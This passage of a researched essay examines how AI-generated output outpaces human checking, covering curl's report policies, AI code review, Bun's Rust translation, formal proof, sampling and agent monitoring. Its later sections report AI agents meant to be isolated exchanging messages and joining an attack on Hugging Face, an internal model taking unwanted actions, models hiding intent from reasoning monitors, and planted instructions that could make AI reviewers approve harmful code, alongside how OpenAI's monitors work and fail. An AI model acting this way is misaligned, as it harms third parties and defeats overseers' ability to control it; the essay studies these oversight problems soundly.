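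The curl team can't simply ignore minor findings. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, the finder can appeal and someone else may list it. Users would then worry about a flaw that curl had not described. The team can refuse reports more firmly only when the supposed flaw could not hurt anyone.

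Ignoring all AI-written reports would be worse. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have closed the channel. Anthropic had also found a high-severity vulnerability in curl earlier in the autumn, apparently the project's first in three years. A single report like that could justify many hours of checking trivial ones.

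The surge in reports may also be temporary. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*, a developer of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, said that AI tools were working through a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that he expected fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg is less sure, because the tools keep improving and developers add new flaws whenever they change the code. In the week to 21 November curl received only eight reports, none of them a vulnerability, but a single week is weak evidence of a trend.

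### Sharing the work of checking

Reviewers are especially hard to add for security reports. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* quotes Stenberg as saying that curl's security team works mostly in private and needs people with an unusual set of advanced skills. Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90 percent of reports in recent years have been below high severity, so most of the work can now be done in public.

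Public reports also give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for less serious flaws and keeps the serious ones private. Secrecy protects users less than it once did, because anyone with the same tools can find the same flaw. Elektroniktidningen quotes HAProxy's Willy Tarreau as calling it pointless to keep such flaws secret when someone else may publish them the next day.

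The early results are encouraging. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November, curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, a yearly record. Only 14 of them had made ten or more commits that year, and five of those 14 were newcomers. Many contributors had at least some help from AI. The public reports gave them problems to work on, though the total also includes everyone who contributed that year before the policy changed.

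Stenberg now spends more time reviewing newcomers' pull requests, but he expects the larger team to be worth it. That is plausible for the five regulars, who are learning the code and may become reviewers, but someone who sends one AI-written fix and never returns only takes up reviewers' time. A project that stops accepting outside contributions to save its reviewers' time may also lose some of its future reviewers.

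### Limits on pull requests

Ronacher argues that a project whose backlog keeps growing has to slow submissions or turn some away. His example is OpenClaw, a free AI agent that had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote *The Final Bottleneck*. Letting the backlog grow does not help, because the code keeps changing while a submission waits. After a while nobody can merge the submission without rewriting it, and its author may have lost interest.

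Refusing a change early is also kinder than leaving it open for months, since the author can take it elsewhere or stop working on it. Pi, another AI coding project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-written pull request. Nobody had time to review it, according to *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), though the code was not necessarily bad.

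A project that receives more changes than it can properly check will leave some unchecked whatever its rules. The objection to such limits is that they turn away good work along with bad, but users lose out only if the changes kept out are better than the ones that get through. Pi's rule uses trust as a rough sign of which changes are good, because reading them would take the time the rule is meant to save.

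curl chose a milder limit after a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests in the autumn of 2026. It allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 reports. He suspected that some contributors sent long AI-written explanations because they did not understand their own changes. Under the quota, they have to finish one change properly before they can send a third.

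### Papers and peer reviews

In science, the people who submit papers are largely the same people who review them, so the number of reviewers grows somewhat with the number of authors. But a researcher who writes three papers a year instead of one does not have three times as many hours to review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 in 2024. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose from about 11,600 for 2025 to about 19,500 for 2026. Submissions were already growing quickly before language models could write papers, so these counts don't show how much of the growth AI caused.

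Conferences can make authors share the work of checking by requiring them to review other people's papers. This helps only if they read those papers. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had classified 21 percent of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from interest in the problem. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. That paper estimated a share of text, while Pangram measured a share of whole reviews, so the two results do not establish a trend.

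If a reviewer gives a paper to a language model and submits the answer, she meets the reviewing requirement in two minutes, but nobody has checked the paper. Requiring more reviews would then produce more text without adding reviewing capacity. This problem doesn't arise when a reviewer reads the paper closely and uses AI only to write up her notes.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a restriction on its computer science section. The section would accept review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and according to the announcement, most were little more than annotated bibliographies. AI had made such papers quick to write because they need no new results.

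This rule saves time for arXiv's volunteer moderators, but it relies on journals and conferences to do the checking, and their reviewers are short of time too. The rule does not affect papers that report new research. A doctoral student who writes a good survey can still publish it, but she may have to wait months before other researchers can read it on arXiv.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

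An honest newcomer has something useful to offer but no record to prove it. The remedies differ greatly in what they ask of her:

| Remedy | Effect on careless senders | Effect on honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | They lose money on most submissions | They must risk money they may not have |
| Lower reputation after bad reports | They open a new account | An honest mistake counts against them |
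| Admission only for trusted people | It keeps most of them out | It keeps them out until someone vouches for them |
| Proof that the work runs | Their invented claims fail | They have some extra work |
| Quota per person | They can send less at a time | Little, for a first submission |
| Closing the door | It keeps them out | It keeps them out |

A deposit works best where a project also pays rewards. Suppose a sender loses a deposit D unless the report is useful. Sending then pays when

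pR > g + (1 − p)D.

If a report has a one in 20 chance of earning a $1,000 reward, a $53 deposit is enough to make sending it unprofitable. A careful newcomer with a 50% chance would still gain about $470 on average. If the project pays no reward, as is now the case at curl, the same newcomer would lose about $26 on average. Stenberg also thought a fee would be hostile in a project meant to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

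A bad record means little if the sender can replace it with a blank one, and no platform can easily remove this weakness of reputation systems. For the penalty to have any force, a project has to treat blank records, and therefore all newcomers, with suspicion. That suspicion makes Pi's rule effective against careless strangers, but also hard on careful ones.

Projects can require proof that the work runs, which is evidence about the report rather than the person. For a bug report, this can be a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. The recipient must be able to run it, because one invented report to curl included made-up output from a debugging tool. AI has made reproducers much easier to write, as Stenberg notes, so the requirement is less of a burden on newcomers but also deters fewer people. It screens out false claims but not trivial ones, since an AI system can also produce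 a working demonstration of a problem that no user would ever encounter. Projects can also have AI systems screen submissions before a person looks at them.

A quota limits how much each person can submit but not how many people submit. With 200 contributors, curl's limit still allows 400 open pull requests. A quota mainly slows people who submit a lot, including good regular contributors, so it suits a project where a few people account for much of the load. It would not have helped much against the bounty reports, because banned senders could return under new names and new senders always seemed to appear.

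Closing submissions saves the most time but also loses the most information. During curl's July break, an outsider who found a serious flaw had to wait until August to report it, while an attacker who found the same flaw could use it at once. Customers with support contracts could still report flaws because they paid for someone to read their reports. Stenberg would like more of the companies that build curl into their products to buy these contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. The contracts would fund checking without asking anything of newcomers, but companies can use curl without paying, and he did not expect many more of them to start paying.

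## Checks done by machines

A team that cannot find more reviewers can replace some human reading with automated tests, AI review or formal proof. It can also have people read a small sample of the work and use statistics to judge the rest.

### Automated tests

Few projects have relied on tests as heavily as Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI agents to translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the agents finished in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,520 hours to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

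Bun's developers had written their tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this let the agents check much of the translation automatically. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

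Sumner still did a lot of checking himself. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output for signs of trouble and changed their instructions when he found any. When agents began to write long comments to justify workarounds, for example, he told the AI reviewers to reject such code. He also compared many old and new files side by side. He estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, while the AI models cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

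The new version passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, which are features that used to work and no longer did. In one case, the old code performed a necessary step inside an internal check. Rust removes that type of check from the version users receive, so the step was removed too, and the feature worked on developers' machines but broke for some users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions, which is a small number for a million lines, but the count includes only problems found by July 2026, before the first full release.

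Translation also suits this method unusually well because the old program defines the right answer. The calendar developer has no old program that adjusts reminders for travellers. If an agent writes both the new code and its tests, it may assume in both that every reminder should follow local time. The tests will then pass, but the user will miss her call with the London office.

Passing tests is a much weaker guarantee when people have to maintain the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed automated tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that researchers use to measure coding agents. The maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects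 had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. METR found much the same gap when it counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80 percent finished, so fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the result.

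The agents had only one attempt, though, while a human author can respond to comments and try again. The same agents might well have passed review on a second attempt, so the study is best read as a measure of what these tests did not check. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also more than a year old by November 2026, and later models may do better.

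Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular solution, so a different solution can fail even if it works. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed failed changes. But researchers had already screened these tests for that fault, and an ordinary company's tests may be worse.

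### AI review

An AI reviewer reads a change, sometimes along with the surrounding code, and comments on it or approves it. Companies also use AI separately to monitor agents while they work. By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data used AI review, according to Infobae, but it produced only 23 percent of review comments and took part in only 10.8 percent of pull requests. Where AI took part, it therefore left about twice as many comments as the average pull request received in total, so its share of comments probably overstates its share of the checking.

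AI review has not clearly made reviewers' workload easier to manage. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, and neither did those who often saw AI comments on changes they reviewed. This might be because overloaded reviewers tend to turn to AI. Low adoption can't explain it, since 82 percent of respondents had used AI for review and 93 percent had seen an AI review bot comment.

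Jellyfish found that changes by its own developers who used an AI reviewer took a median of 17.8 hours from start to finish, compared with 5.5 hours for its other developers. The company attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers, because the developers who used the AI reviewer opened about twice as many pull requests.

AI review saves people time only if they read less as a result. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and its AI reviewer flags 90 percent of the faulty changes (45) and 10 percent of the good ones (95). If people read only those 140, at half an hour each, they spend 70 hours instead of 500, and five faulty changes get through unread. If they read all 1,000 anyway, they still spend 500 hours, plus any time needed to sort out the false alarms. Most of the engineers in the LeadDev survey said that people at their companies still reviewed most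 or all AI-written code, which may be why the time savings are so hard to see.

Some companies let AI reviewers decide whether to approve code changes. Wang (2026) writes in *Code review bottlenecks* that the median wait for a first review at Assembled, the software company he co-founded, rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after the company adopted coding agents. It then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. He calls the early results very promising, but he is judging his own company's system.

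Whether such approvals are safe depends on how many errors AI reviewers miss, and the evidence on that is poor. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 percent said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 35 percent said that the comments were inaccurate at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that sounded sensible but were wrong, so that developers who followed them added new faults to working code. These answers probably understate the misses, because reviewers can't report errors that both they and the AI overlooked.

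The Bun translation provides some evidence that AI reviewers can catch serious faults. In one case, an AI reviewer found that the new code would free memory that another part of the program was still using. The code had compiled and looked plausible. But successes like this don't show what share of faults AI review catches. To measure that, researchers would have to give human and AI reviewers the same changes with known defects. Monperrus, who wants to end most human code review, lists this comparison as future work and grants that, without it, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

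### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose that each misses 20 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, both overlook 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they miss the same defects, both overlook 20 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. More generally, two reviewers who each miss a share m of the defects together miss

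m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12 percent, three times as many as independent reviewers would.

A less accurate second reviewer may be more useful than a more accurate one if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20 percent of defects, a second that independently misses 40 percent would bring the combined misses down to 8 percent. This is a good reason to keep ordinary tests and some human reading, even where an AI reviewer catches more defects than either.

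AI review at many companies seems to provide little independent checking. Kerner reports that 47 percent of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A model that misinterpreted the time-zone request when writing the code could easily make the same mistake when reviewing it.

Sumner tried to reduce this problem by showing his AI reviewers only the change, without the author's reasoning, and telling them to assume it was wrong. An error in the author's explanation could therefore not mislead them. But versions of Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Two of these reviewers examined every line, yet 19 regressions reached the merged version, most of them from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, although a tired human comparing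 the two versions might have missed the same errors.

Monperrus proposes using several AI reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change can merge. He leaves open whether models from one family share blind spots that a model from another family would not have. Different companies probably train their models on much of the same public code, so the models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent even across families.

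It is hard to tell whether AI reviewers are independent by comparing the errors they find. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more than half of the respondents had seen or used several AI reviewers, or several passes by one, on the same change. Interviewees noticed that the reviewers sometimes raised the same issues. But if two independent reviewers each catch 80 percent of defects, both will catch the same 64 percent, so even independent reviewers can overlap a lot.

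A company could get a better answer if it planted known defects and counted those that both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer misses ten out of 50. If their misses are independent, about two defects should escape both. If eight do, the correlation between their misses is 0.75, and the second reviewer adds very little.

Extra AI reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each independently flags 10 percent of good changes, two together flag 19 percent and three flag 27 percent. A person has to look at those changes, so a team that adds AI reviewers for safety saves less human time than it hoped.

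### Formal proof

A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. The author writes the claim and the proof in a precise language, and a proof checker such as Lean then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Readers who trust the checker don't need to follow the proof, however long it is.

Machine-checked proofs could save experts a lot of reading. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced with AI, some of them with machine-checked proofs. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, the whole set would take 14,440 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. If every manuscript had a machine-checked proof and an expert needed only an hour to read the statements of its results, the total would fall to 722 hours. Mathematicians still have to follow the argument in manuscripts without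 such a proof.

Someone must also check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a function sorts lists of numbers, and writes that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to state that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

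Mathematical statements can go wrong in similar ways. Any claim about all even primes greater than two is true because no such primes exist. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a paper may change meaning. A proof checker accepts valid proofs of all these statements because it can't check whether they match what the author meant.

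AI makes mistakes in formal statements a more practical worry. A person trying to prove a badly written statement will often notice that the proof is suspiciously easy, but an AI system searching for anything the checker will accept may just use the mistake. The statement can also be hard to read, since a one-line theorem may rest on hundreds of lines of definitions. Journals would still need people to judge whether a result is new or interesting, because a valid proof does not establish either.

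A full proof is rarely practical for ordinary software because few teams have a complete description of what their program should do. Compilers, which turn code into a form computers can run, can prove narrower claims. Rust's compiler rules out several common memory errors, including those that had affected Bun for years, except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe. About 4 percent of Bun's new code, or 27,000 lines, is in such blocks. A person reading 400 lines an hour could get through them in about 68 hours.

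That would save a reviewer a lot of work if memory errors were the only concern. The reviewer would also have to read some of the code around each block, because a mistake there can make the block unsafe in practice. And the compiler cannot check whether a reminder should go off at nine Tokyo time or nine London time.

### Reading a sample

People can also check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a share d of all items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − d)ⁿ. With a defect rate of 1 percent, a sample of 299 items would be entirely clean slightly less than 5 percent of the time. A clinic that reads 299 randomly chosen AI-drafted replies and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 1 percent. The sample size needed barely depends on how many replies the clinic sends, so a clinic that sends 10,000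 a month could read only 299 of them.

The calculation holds only if the reader catches every error in the sample. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors planted in AI drafts. If the clinic's readers do the same, the clinic can conclude from 299 apparently clean replies only that the error rate is below about 3 percent, and it would need about 900 to conclude that the rate is below 1 percent. Sampling does at least make careful reading practical, since a doctor checking 299 replies can spend far longer on each than one checking 10,000.

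Sampling works badly for rare, severe errors. At an error rate just under 1 percent, almost 100 of 10,000 replies are faulty, and a misspelled street name counts the same as a fatal dose. If only one of the 10,000 replies contains a fatal dose, a random sample of 299 has a 3 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, the clinic would have to read 9,500 replies, which saves almost no work. If the clinic checks the sample after sending the replies, it may also find the error too late.

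The clinic could do better if it read every reply that mentions a drug and sampled the rest. Software teams can likewise read every change to payments or passwords. In Kerner's article, Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, recommends that an engineer who owns the affected area review such changes. Choosing what to read by risk depends on someone recognising the dangerous items in advance. A change to a button's colour could break the payment page, but it would go into the lightly sampled group.

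A clean sample also goes out of date when a company switches to a new AI model or uses its current one for different work, because the new output may contain different errors. The count then has to start again.

### The case for ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that automated checks have become good enough for most teams to stop requiring human review. He would have AI agents review routine changes, such as small features, bug fixes and updates to third-party code. People would see a summary of what the agents had agreed and step in when an agent was uncertain or a change was risky. They would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

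He makes three claims:

1. AI agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people can.
2. People who review AI-written code give no real assurance and cannot keep up with its volume.
3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

Some companies let code ship without human review. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. At CodeRabbit, according to Gill, most low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without requesting it lose this freedom until their record improves. In contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request, both for security and because someone needs to take responsibility.

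Monperrus supports his first claim partly with SWE-bench, on which the best agents solve more than 80 percent of problems. METR's study weakens this evidence, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Also, the benchmark measures how well agents fix problems, while his proposal depends on how well they find other agents' mistakes. An agent could be good at both, but a high score on SWE-bench doesn't establish that.

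Review also has purposes other than finding defects. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had built his own AI reviewer but was reluctant to let it run unattended, because reviewing was his main way of keeping track of the product. Monperrus would have people do this through documentation, mentoring and design discussions instead. That might work, but these activities also take people's time, which his cost comparison leaves out.

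His second claim is more convincing. People do approve large changes without much scrutiny, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that they will often trust code that looks right. But this also counts against his proposal, because an engineer who can't find an error in the code has even less chance of finding it in a summary of what AI reviewers agreed. In his system, people would mostly depend on the agents to report their own uncertainty.

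Monperrus answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that an attacker could hide an instruction in a comment or other text that gets an AI reviewer to approve harmful code. He accepts that nobody has a complete defence, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. Using several AI reviewers would help only if the same instruction didn't fool them all.

Another objection is that AI agents may not understand a program's long-term design. He replies that teams should settle the design in separate documents and meetings, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller matters. This was reasonable in 2013, when his main evidence was new, but the survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that authors now leave more of the design discussion until review. Teams that ended human review would first have to move that discussion back before review.

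He also compares AI review with automated tests, which already block changes without a named person behind every verdict. The comparison works well for rejections, because an author can appeal to a person, but less well for approvals. A passed test shows that the program gave the expected result in one case, while an approval means the whole change is fit to use.

The third claim depends on numbers that Monperrus does not estimate. Suppose a human review takes half an hour and costs $50. It pays for itself if the chance that the reviewer catches an error the agents missed, multiplied by the cost of that error, is more than $50. If the error would cost $10,000, the chance has to be more than one in 200. For a routine change with good tests, the chance could easily be lower, in which case the company would save money by skipping the review. If the error would cost $1 million, the chance only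 has to be more than one in 20,000.

A company could estimate these chances by having experienced engineers carefully read a random sample of the changes its agents had approved. Finding no costly errors in about 600 changes would be enough to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 200. Showing that they occur in fewer than one in 20,000 would require reading about 60,000 changes, which would take 30,000 hours at half an hour each. Few companies could spare that much of their engineers' time, so for the most expensive errors they will have to decide without knowing how often their AI reviewers fail.

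## Does limited human review limit safe oversight?

A company that doesn't know how often its AI reviewers miss a million-dollar error can keep people reading, provided it has enough of them. The oversight claim is that it won't, and that AI will become less safe to use as a result. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone has to catch serious errors with a check that people can trust.
2. AI output grows faster than reviewing capacity.
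3. No other check is yet as trustworthy as human review.
4. Competition rewards companies for using output unchecked instead of waiting.

If all four are true, companies will increasingly use AI output without a check that can catch its serious errors (unverified deployment). Without competitive pressure, a shortage of reviewers would cause delays but not danger. The shortage would hardly matter if machines could check output as reliably as people.

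### Products, actions and conduct

Suppose the calendar developer asks an agent to clear out old reminder records. A colleague can review the product, the clean-up code, before anyone merges it. The developer can approve or refuse each action, such as a command that deletes records from the live database. Someone can also monitor the agent's conduct over the whole session, and might notice it searching for passwords that the job doesn't require.

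Reviewing pull requests, approving an agent's actions and monitoring its conduct require people's attention at different times. A pull request can wait, but an agent that asks permission stops work until it gets an answer, which gives the user a reason to answer quickly. Someone monitoring conduct has to notice trouble before it does damage, without being asked for a decision. Evidence about pull requests is therefore weak evidence of how well people approve actions or monitor conduct.

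OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why approving actions one by one doesn't work well for agents that run for hours or days. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI learned this when an internal model took unwanted actions during limited use. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built a monitor that follows the entire session and can stop the work and prompt the user to review it. Reviewing only the finished code can also miss what an agent did along the way.

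### How much there is to check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read the lines whether or not they are valuable. An engineer who used to review for 3.2 hours a week, the average in Google's logs, would need almost 26 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

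Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, and missed the rest. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the AI reviewer can catch some that people don't.

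Agents' conduct produces far more material to review than their code does. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or almost ten a minute. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

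Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Reading them at an hour each would have taken three people almost 11 weeks of full-time work, and the transcripts were extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

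However, stopping an incident takes much less reading than reconstructing it. Someone who saw a single early message between supposedly isolated agents could have halted the test without reading the other 70,000. Given the numbers, people almost certainly can't read everything, but they don't have to if something else reliably picks out what they need to see.

### What happens when people approve actions

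Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. They probably think harder about one important decision than about the hundredth small one, though they may just have more opinions about plans.

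Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

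Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because they caught just six of the 116 that it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder than average for people to catch.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, though, since they were not working on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

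Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and unflagged sessions could show a different pattern.

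Human review doesn't seem to be more reliable than automated checks when people approve single commands in the middle of other work, though arguments about oversight tend to assume it is. Adding reviewers for these approvals would improve safety very little, because someone who approves commands by reflex will do so no matter how many colleagues share the job. This doesn't apply to careful reading, and Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

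### How OpenAI plans to monitor agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which machines do most of the monitoring and people decide the most serious cases. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern.

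If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If 20 alarms arrive at once and the staff can clear only five in time, the other 15 runs stop. A shortage of reviewers therefore loses OpenAI some research time but doesn't let the runs continue unchecked. The danger is that staff tired of stopped runs may raise the threshold for an alarm.

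This kind of monitoring can greatly reduce how much people have to review. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is about seven alerts a day, compared with more than 65,000 sessions a day even if the total was only 10 million. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

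It is much harder to know what the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees can't report conduct they didn't notice. OpenAI also replayed some earlier incidents with its newer session monitor, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be of low severity. But the replay covered only a small set of known problems, and future problems may look different.

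The plan has other limits:

- **Coverage.** Earlier monitoring did not extend to every training and test run in which models used tools. The new rules cover all such runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all such evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. For Astra, a more capable model, they cover all use with tools.
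- **Speed.** Up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. At the average rate in METR's investigation, agents would exchange more than 500 messages and files in that time.
- **Cost.** OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.
- **Honesty.** The system relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes earlier OpenAI research which found that this method doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

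AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, as AI reviewers can. Nobody has shown that either automated or human monitoring can be trusted to catch rare, serious misconduct. But no company could hire enough people to monitor agents on this scale, so in practice the choice is usually between an imperfect automated monitor and no monitor.

### Why a company might not wait

A company that can't check its AI output could simply leave it unused. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why it might not. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Their model arranges all tasks on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In its simpler version, the cost of automating task *i* is

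*i* / K,

where K stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost of verifying the result is

w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to reveal itself, so checking the investment costs far more. A company automates a task if that costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify it if that costs less than a fixed budget, B.

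If the wage is 1 and K is 0.4, companies automate the easiest 40 percent of tasks. Suppose they can afford to verify half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. Then 20 percent of all tasks are automated with an affordable check and 20 percent without one. If K doubles, both shares rise to 40 percent. The share of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check therefore doubles along with safe automation, even if verification costs no more than before.

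Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become more expensive too. In their model, people gain experience by doing the work, so experience declines as AI takes over. If experience (S) falls by a fifth, each check costs 25 percent more. If companies can then afford to verify only 40 percent of tasks at each level instead of 50, unchecked automation in the example rises from 40 to 48 percent of all tasks. Experts with scarce experience may also demand higher wages.

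The pressure to use unchecked work comes from who pays for mistakes. Suppose an agent does a job that saves a company $100, and a proper check would cost $150. One job in 1,000 contains an error that does $500,000 of damage, which averages $500 per job, and the company has to pay only a tenth of the damage. It then has three options:

| Choice | Company's average result per job | Average harm to others |
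|---|---|---|
| Use the work unchecked | $100 − $50 = $50 gain | $450 |
| Check it properly first | $100 − $150 = $50 loss | None, if the check works |
| Don't use it | $0 | None |

The company is best off using the work unchecked, although society as a whole loses $400 per job. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would bear that loss itself and would rather wait. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for such risks. In this example, the company has an incentive to skip checking even without a competitor, though one that already uses unchecked work would make waiting more costly.

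### What the model takes for granted

Some of the model's bleakest results come from taking the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that liability and insurance could change the budget. If companies respond to larger risks by spending more on checks, the unchecked share will grow more slowly.

The model also defines verification so that some of it is always left to people. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test, that check counts as execution. The tens of thousands of tests that checked Bun's translation would therefore not count as verification. People could spend far less time checking than they do today, and the model would still describe whatever checking remained as the constraint.

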